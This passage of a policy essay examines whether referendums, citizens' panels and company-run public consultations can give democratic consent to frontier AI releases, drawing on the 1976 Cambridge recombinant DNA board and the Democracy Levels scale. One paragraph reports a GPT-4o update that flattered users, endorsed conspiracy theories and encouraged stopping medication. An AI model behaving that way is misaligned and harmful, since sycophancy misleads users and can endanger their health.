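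In an election, voters choose people and authorise them to make laws within the limits of their offices. The new Congress would be within its rights to pass the Sanders and Casar bill, a weaker one or none, but its members couldn't truthfully say that voters had chosen that outcome. If Congress passed a law requiring public approval for releases, that would probably be enough for Lazar and Pascal, though a strict populist would want something more direct.

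Only a referendum can give majority consent in the strict sense, and only on the question asked and for the people registered to vote. The United States has no national referendum, though many states allow votes on their own laws. The time needed to hold a referendum is another obstacle. Austrians voted on the Zwentendorf nuclear plant 130 days after parliament passed the law. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after announcing that it might have critical cyber capabilities. A vote on the Austrian timetable would have fallen on December 15, four weeks after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra.

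Delaying a model's release for a referendum might be worthwhile for a few very dangerous models, but voters would soon tire of voting on the rest. A referendum on a lasting rule makes more sense. Voters could decide, for example, whether any company may release a model at the Critical level without a public body's permission, and they could do so before anyone knew which company would reach that level next.

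In a Swiss referendum in November 2005, about 56% of those voting approved a five-year moratorium on growing genetically modified crops commercially. Voters didn't need to judge each new crop variety, and the time limit meant that somebody would have to revisit the question. Parliament extended the moratorium repeatedly without holding another referendum, and it was still in force twenty years later.

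## Whether citizens' panels can stand in for a majority

A panel of citizens can spend months questioning witnesses about a risk that most voters would consider for a few minutes before a referendum. But it can't give majority consent, because nearly all citizens have no part in it. Whether it is an adequate substitute depends on what panels do in practice. Cambridge, Massachusetts, provided an early test in 1976, after scientists had tried to settle a similar problem among themselves.

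### Asilomar and the Cambridge board

In the early 1970s biologists learned to cut DNA out of one organism and splice it into another, a technique called recombinant DNA. Some of them worried about what they might make with experiments such as a proposal to put a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut. In 1974 leading biologists asked their colleagues to suspend the riskiest work, and in February 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume it.

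Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, describes how participants at the Asilomar conference approved a set of safety rules by a show of hands just before lunch on the last day, with four or five people against. One objector complained that he hadn't seen the final wording. The day before, participants had received an open letter from Science for the People, a group of radical scientists, which argued that molecular biologists couldn't regulate recombinant DNA research wisely on their own and that the public had to take part. The conference never formally discussed the letter. The day after the vote, a committee at the National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, adopted the biologists' statement as interim rules for laboratories with federal support.

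The biologists deserve credit for stopping when no law required it. But nearly everyone who voted worked in the field that the rules would govern.

The following year Harvard planned a laboratory in Cambridge for "P3" experiments, which needed the second-highest of four containment levels. Some of its own biologists objected, and crowds packed the city's hearings. According to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*, the city council voted 5 to 4 on July 7, 1976, for a three-month moratorium on P3 and P4 experiments and a board to review them.

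James Sullivan, the city manager, appointed nine residents, including a structural engineer, a public health nurse, a former mayor and a nun from a Catholic hospital. His memo for the City of Cambridge (1976) gives his reasons. He decided against a board of scientists because scientists were the people in dispute, and he doubted he could find knowledgeable ones who hadn't already made up their minds. He also decided against mixing supporters and opponents with a few neutral citizens, since the two camps would spend their time trying to win over the neutrals. Because he didn't draw lots, the panel was not a mini-public in the usual sense. The health commissioner, the first chairman, gave up his vote because of a possible conflict of interest.

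The board heard 75 hours of testimony from at least 35 people and deliberated for another 25, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Testing ‘God’s Law’*. In December it concluded unanimously that P3 research could go ahead under the NIH rules if scientists also used a weakened strain of bacteria that rarely survives outside a laboratory, tested their organisms for resistance to antibiotics, and checked whether any had settled in the guts of laboratory workers.

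*Dealing With Experts* (Park and Thacher, 1977) prints comments by board member Sheldon Krimsky, who noticed that many scientists' assurances of safety rested on analogies and extrapolation from very little data. It also quotes the board's report, which held that no knowledge justifies exposing the public to risks "unless an informed citizenry is willing to accept those risks." That is close to the populist view, but the board's eight members were unelected and had just accepted a risk on behalf of about 100,000 neighbours.

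The board could only advise the health commissioner, and the elected council had to decide what to do. On February 7, 1977, the council turned the board's recommendations into law by nine votes to none. The City of Cambridge's *Ordinance for the Use of Recombinant DNA Molecule Technology* (1977) set a fine of $200 for each day of violation, let the city close an offending laboratory, and banned experiments more dangerous than those the board had reviewed. Mayor Alfred Vellucci had wanted to ban all the research. Dalton's *City Council Approves DNA Research* reports that Vellucci voted for the ordinance only after his own proposal had failed, and filed an affidavit to record his opposition. Another councillor argued that a ban would be useless because scientists would work in their basements in the next town, which is much the same argument AI developers make about their rivals.

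The outcome looks good in hindsight. Cambridge Day reported in 2026 that the oversight committee created by the ordinance still exists, that 130 biotechnology companies hold permits for biological research in the city, and that nobody has linked a public health crisis to recombinant DNA research anywhere. This doesn't prove that the board judged the risk correctly, since the research might have been equally safe without the board. But the board did show that laypeople facing a frightening technology don't necessarily panic or do whatever experts tell them.

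The board couldn't consider who would profit from genetic engineering or how people might use it, because Sullivan had asked only whether the experiments might harm public health in Cambridge. The Harvard geneticist George Church, who took part in the early research, told The Harvard Crimson that the debate was almost entirely about accidents and ignored deliberate misuse. A review of Astra that left out misuse would have missed most of what worried OpenAI.

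### What AI companies have asked the public

Several AI companies have organised public consultations since 2023, mostly on narrower questions than the one in Cambridge. One was Collective Constitutional AI, which Garrison Lovely mocked in his newsletter. Anthropic ran it with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways of gathering public opinion. In 2023 about 1,000 Americans used an online platform called Polis to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. They wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers merged duplicates, reworded the most widely supported statements as a constitution, and trained a research model on it. About half of the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's own. The model trained on the public's constitution was as capable as the one trained on Anthropic's and showed less social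 bias in tests.

Anthropic used one clause from the public's constitution, on respect for disability rights, to train a model it released. The company's own staff wrote the much longer constitution it published in January 2026.

Participants in this exercise voted on short statements without questioning experts or talking to each other, so they didn't deliberate in Joshua Cohen's or Jürgen Habermas's sense. The exercise was more like a poll in which the respondents write the questions.

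In 2023, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each, under a programme called Democratic Inputs, to test methods such as video discussions and chatbots that ask people about their values. It suggested subjects such as how far an assistant should adapt to its user's tastes and whether it should offer emotional support. The company then set up a team to continue the work. In August 2025, OpenAI reported on a survey in which more than 1,000 people from around the world ranked its models' answers to contentious questions. Their preferences mostly agreed with the Model Spec, OpenAI's written rules for how its models should behave. Where they differed, OpenAI chose which suggestions to adopt and changed some of the rules.

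Meta's Community Forums come closer to a citizens' assembly. Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, describes how Meta and Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, where she is associate director, recruit representative samples in several countries. Participants receive briefing papers, talk in small groups and question experts. Two forums on AI chatbots and agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) brought together 1,500 people from six countries. Participants were open to many uses of chatbots as long as companies properly informed users.

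It is hard to tell how much the forums changed at Meta. The company had been holding its AI forums for about two years when Reuters reported in August 2025 that its internal rules had allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Siu took the reporting as a reminder that the same few people often write such rules in private.

Her laboratory then announced an industry-wide forum on AI agents, to begin that autumn. The forum's partners included Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and the AI developer Cohere. The companies would learn directly what users want from agents, and Siu hoped the forum would also help them develop common standards.

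The Collective Intelligence Project has run international surveys called Global Dialogues, in which people answer questions and vote on one another's ideas. The ninth round asked 1,103 people in 69 countries about AI in public decisions. For community decisions, 49.7% most wanted to decide for themselves with an AI explaining the issues, and only 3.7% most wanted an AI to decide for them. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than people, 65.8% said it should never set the rules everyone lives under. The organisers warn that two thirds of the participants were under 35 and that all of them needed reliable internet access, so the survey isn't a representative poll of any country.

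In the ninth round, 48.7% of respondents said one of the main things stopping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view wouldn't change anything. This finding is awkward for everybody who runs these exercises.

The organisers of these exercises never asked whether a company should release a particular model. Except in the ninth Global Dialogue, which was about government, they mostly asked how an AI system should behave once people have it. The Cambridge board considered whether a group of experts should be allowed to go ahead at all, which is much more like the question about Astra.

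### How much power the panels had

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, offer a way to compare such exercises. They borrow the idea from the levels engineers use for self-driving cars, which describe how much of the driving a person has handed to the machine. Their Democracy Levels describe how much of a decision an organisation has handed to a democratic process:

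- *Level 0.* The organisation decides alone.
- *Level 1.* A democratic process gives advice, which the organisation interprets as it likes.
- *Level 2.* The process produces a finished decision. It takes effect unless the organisation changes or vetoes it on grounds, or by a procedure, fixed beforehand.
- *Level 3.* The decision is binding, provided it is feasible and legal.
- *Level 4.* A binding process starts automatically when some condition is met, so the organisation can't avoid it by never asking.
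- *Level 5.* Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes take place.

Ovadya and colleagues place Collective Constitutional AI at the step from level 0 to level 1. Anthropic would have reached level 2 if it had committed in advance to criteria for accepting or rejecting the public's principles. They put Meta's Community Forums at level 1, and by the same test OpenAI's survey and Stanford's industry-wide forum belong there too. The Global Dialogues hardly fit the scale, because they aren't tied to any particular organisation's decision.

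The highest level that a technology company has reached in their examples is 4, for Meta's Oversight Board, which makes binding rulings on individual posts on Meta's social networks. But the board's members are mostly lawyers, academics and journalists, and Meta never designed it to represent the public. Because a company can hand over power without giving it to the public, Ovadya and colleagues grade the quality of a process separately. They ask, for instance, whether the participants are representative and well informed, and whether outsiders can follow what the participants did. They also warn that a company that binds itself to a badly run process may be binding itself to a bad decision.

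The Cambridge board would also score just level 1, since it could only advise. But it had far more effect than any of the AI panels because it reported to a city that could fine Harvard and shut its laboratories, whereas the AI panels reported to the companies whose products they were discussing. As in Paris, residents could also vote out the councillors who had the final say.

Ovadya and colleagues want panels for only some decisions. They see the strongest case for sharing power when a decision harms or benefits third parties who can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort. Their examples include the safety thresholds that a model must meet before release, and they suggest that a company could put release decisions at level 2. At that level, a panel could have told OpenAI not to release Astra, and the company could have overruled it only on grounds it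 had published before anyone knew the panel's decision.

### Whether the public would have agreed

Deliberation is supposed to change people's minds, so a panel that ends up disagreeing with the public hasn't necessarily failed. But if the panel is to stand in for a majority, it matters whether the majority would accept its conclusions. The clearest evidence comes from the few places where voters made the final decision on a panel's proposal.

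| Proposal | Support in the panel | Support in the referendum |
|---|---|---|
| Same-sex marriage, Ireland | 79% (2013) | 62% (2015) |
| Legal abortion, Ireland | 64% (2017) | 66% (2018) |
| New voting system, British Columbia | 95% (2004) | 58% (2005) |
| New voting system, Ontario | 92% (2007) | 37% (2007) |

In Ireland the referendum results were fairly close to the panels' votes, although a third of the 2013 panel's members were politicians and the abortion referendum asked a slightly different question from the one the panel had answered. In Canada the two panels were almost unanimous, yet in the referendums one proposal fell just short of the 60% it needed and the other lost badly. Irish voters had been arguing about marriage and abortion for decades, while few Canadians had strong opinions about electoral formulas. Frontier AI is probably in between, since many people have strong feelings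 about it but few know what a cyber safeguard does.

In British Columbia, voters who knew more about the panel were more likely to support its proposal. This suggests that a panel is better at predicting what people would think if they paid attention than what they think now. Such a prediction is a form of hypothetical consent, with the weakness that hypothetical consent always has. (Four cases are also very few, and governments choose which proposals to put to a vote.)

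Cambridge never held a referendum. Park and Thacher report, based on two councillors' accounts, that many residents were suspicious of the research and that some wanted to ban it outright. The board's unanimity therefore doesn't show that the city was close to unanimous.

### Losing and accepting it

Even a majority decision leaves some people on the losing side, and political scientists call their willingness to accept the result "losers' consent". The Cambridge board earned some of this consent from at least one opponent. The biologist George Wald remained opposed to the research, but he told Dalton, in *DNA, Eventually*, that the board had educated itself and "exercised sober judgement." Matthew Meselson, a biochemist who supported the research, also praised the board. Both men had followed the dispute closely, and it is harder to know how people who never heard the evidence feel about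 losing.

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) studied people on the losing side of a vote. They asked 181 people in the United States, recruited through a website that pays participants, to vote on three proposals about work, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. The researchers then told everyone that the decision had gone against them, whichever way they had voted.

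About half of the participants had first given an AI system a 45-minute spoken interview about their lives and opinions. About half, including both interviewed and non-interviewed participants, could explore a display before they learned the result. The display showed where other people stood on the proposal and played recordings of them describing their own experiences.

Among people who hadn't given an interview, the display raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, which is a fairly large effect. Their willingness to abide by the decision rose by about half as much, and the evidence for that increase was weaker. Among people who had given an interview, the display raised trust by only about 0.18 standard deviations. Fulay and colleagues suggest that these participants had invested more in the process and so took losing harder. People who saw the display reported somewhat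 more change in their own views, but the display had no clear effect on average support for the proposals.

The result is mildly encouraging for panels, because hearing other people's reasons helped most among those who had contributed least. But everyone in the experiment had cast a vote, which most of the public would not do if a panel decided on an AI release. The decisions were also imaginary, so participants had no real stake in them.

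To make the results believable, the researchers chose who appeared in the display so that the crowd seemed to support whatever the participant had opposed. Participants who lost came to trust a majority that the researchers had arranged. This was a reasonable way to run an experiment, but it shows that people's acceptance of a decision is poor evidence that anyone had the right to make it. A company could use a similar display to make an unpopular release more acceptable without giving anybody a say.

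A survey experiment in Belgium comes closer to the position of outsiders. In a study published in 2023, Lisa van Dijk and Jonas Lefevere gave about 3,100 people descriptions of political decisions, some of which involved a citizens' panel. Compared with when politicians had decided alone, people supported the political system more when the government adopted all of the panel's recommendations and less when it rejected them. If people judge companies in the same way, a developer that consults a panel about a release and then overrules it could be trusted less than one that never consulted a panel.

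### Keeping up with releases

The Cambridge board reported 137 days after Sullivan announced its members. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days apart, so an equally long review of the first would not have finished before the second came out.

Cambridge could take its time because the experiments had stopped. The council extended its three-month moratorium for another three months, and then for 30 more days while it considered the board's report. The delay had little effect on Harvard, whose laboratory wasn't ready, but the last extension held up work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had some P3 laboratories waiting. Nothing stops an AI company from releasing a model while a panel discusses it, so without a similar pause, the model may already be released by the time the panel finishes.

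Ovadya and colleagues accept that democratic processes can be very slow, but think that better methods, some of them using AI, could make them faster. They have a point about collecting opinions, since Fulay and colleagues' AI interviewer collected more than 90 long interviews in two days, which no human team of ordinary size could have done. But the Cambridge board took months because its members had to listen to witnesses who contradicted one another and work out whom to believe, and AI can't do that for them without taking over some of their judgement.

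The city's ordinance created a standing committee to check each research proposal against the rules and to review any experiment that the NIH had moved to a lower level of containment. This was a better way to keep up than reconvening the board for every experiment. Under the Cambridge Public Health Department's *Recombinant DNA Ordinance* (2022), a change to the federal definitions on which the city's rules depend counts as approved if the health commissioner doesn't act on it within 60 days.

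The citizens' board lay dormant from 1977 until 1980, when the council revived it to look at a different kind of question, manufacturing with DNA (McKibben, 1980, *City Committee Will Study Manufacture Using DNA*). A similar arrangement for AI would call a panel when models reach a new level of danger and leave officials to handle each new version. Somebody would still have to notice that a new version was different in kind, which is harder than telling a factory from a laboratory. GPT-6.1 Astra looked like a routine update until OpenAI tested it.

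The public can respond much faster after a release. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. Users complained online that the updated model flattered them, endorsed conspiracy theories and encouraged people to stop taking their medicine. OpenAI reversed the update about a week later. Dai and colleagues want a permanent system in which people report bad experiences, somebody looks for patterns in the reports, and certain patterns lead to action. They compare it to the American system for reporting possible side effects of vaccines.

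Such a system might catch faults that harm a few hundred people but aren't funny or shocking enough to spread on social media. It would suit ordinary faults in a product that the company can withdraw, but it wouldn't help with published weights or an attack on a hospital. People who complain after a release are also in a weaker position than people whose agreement the company needed beforehand.

### The charge of market research

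Critics such as Lovely say these exercises are only market research, because the companies pick the questions and can disregard the answers. The legal scholar Gilad Abiri makes a related complaint about Anthropic writing its own constitution. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) argues that when a company chooses the principles for a system many people depend on, it is in effect telling the public to trust it with political decisions. Abiri thinks principles get political legitimacy from a community that has argued over them and adopted them, so a company can't make its principles legitimate by improving them. He would have the public draft a constitution that all frontier models in a country must follow.

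Organisers' first answer is that deliberation produces something a focus group doesn't. Siu, who has organised hundreds of deliberative forums, says people leave them better informed and better able to weigh one aim against another. Participants also raise questions that a company's own staff have missed. Organisers can learn what people prefer after hearing the objections, whereas market research measures what customers already prefer.

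That is a real difference in method, but it doesn't resolve the complaint about power. Siu herself says that the industry-wide forum will show companies what users want and help them build trust with those users, and both are useful for marketing. But she also writes that "voluntary experiments aren't enough" and wants governments to give companies reasons to include the public routinely.

The other answer is that companies need to start small. Ovadya and colleagues think organisations need practice, and that handing over too much power at once can backfire. They hope the levels will make it easier to notice when a company claims to be more democratic than it is. Starting small is reasonable as long as companies go on to higher levels. Anthropic's experiment in 2023 and OpenAI's survey in 2025 both gave the public advisory power over a chatbot's behaviour, so the two companies had barely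 moved up the scale in two years.

The charge therefore fairly describes the power that companies have given away so far, though it is unfair to the organisers' methods and motives. A better test of a panel's power is whether it could make the company do something the company didn't want to do. Changing a product isn't enough, because market research does that too. The Cambridge board passed the test with the council's help, since Harvard had to accept precautions that its scientists considered unnecessary.

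A developer could pass this test by letting a panel decide whether its next model meets the conditions for release, and by giving up the right to overrule the panel for commercial reasons. It would also need a way to make that promise binding. Ovadya and colleagues list a company's legal and technical ability to bind itself among the requirements of a democratic process, because directors who make such a promise can usually withdraw it later, when a rival is about to release something better.
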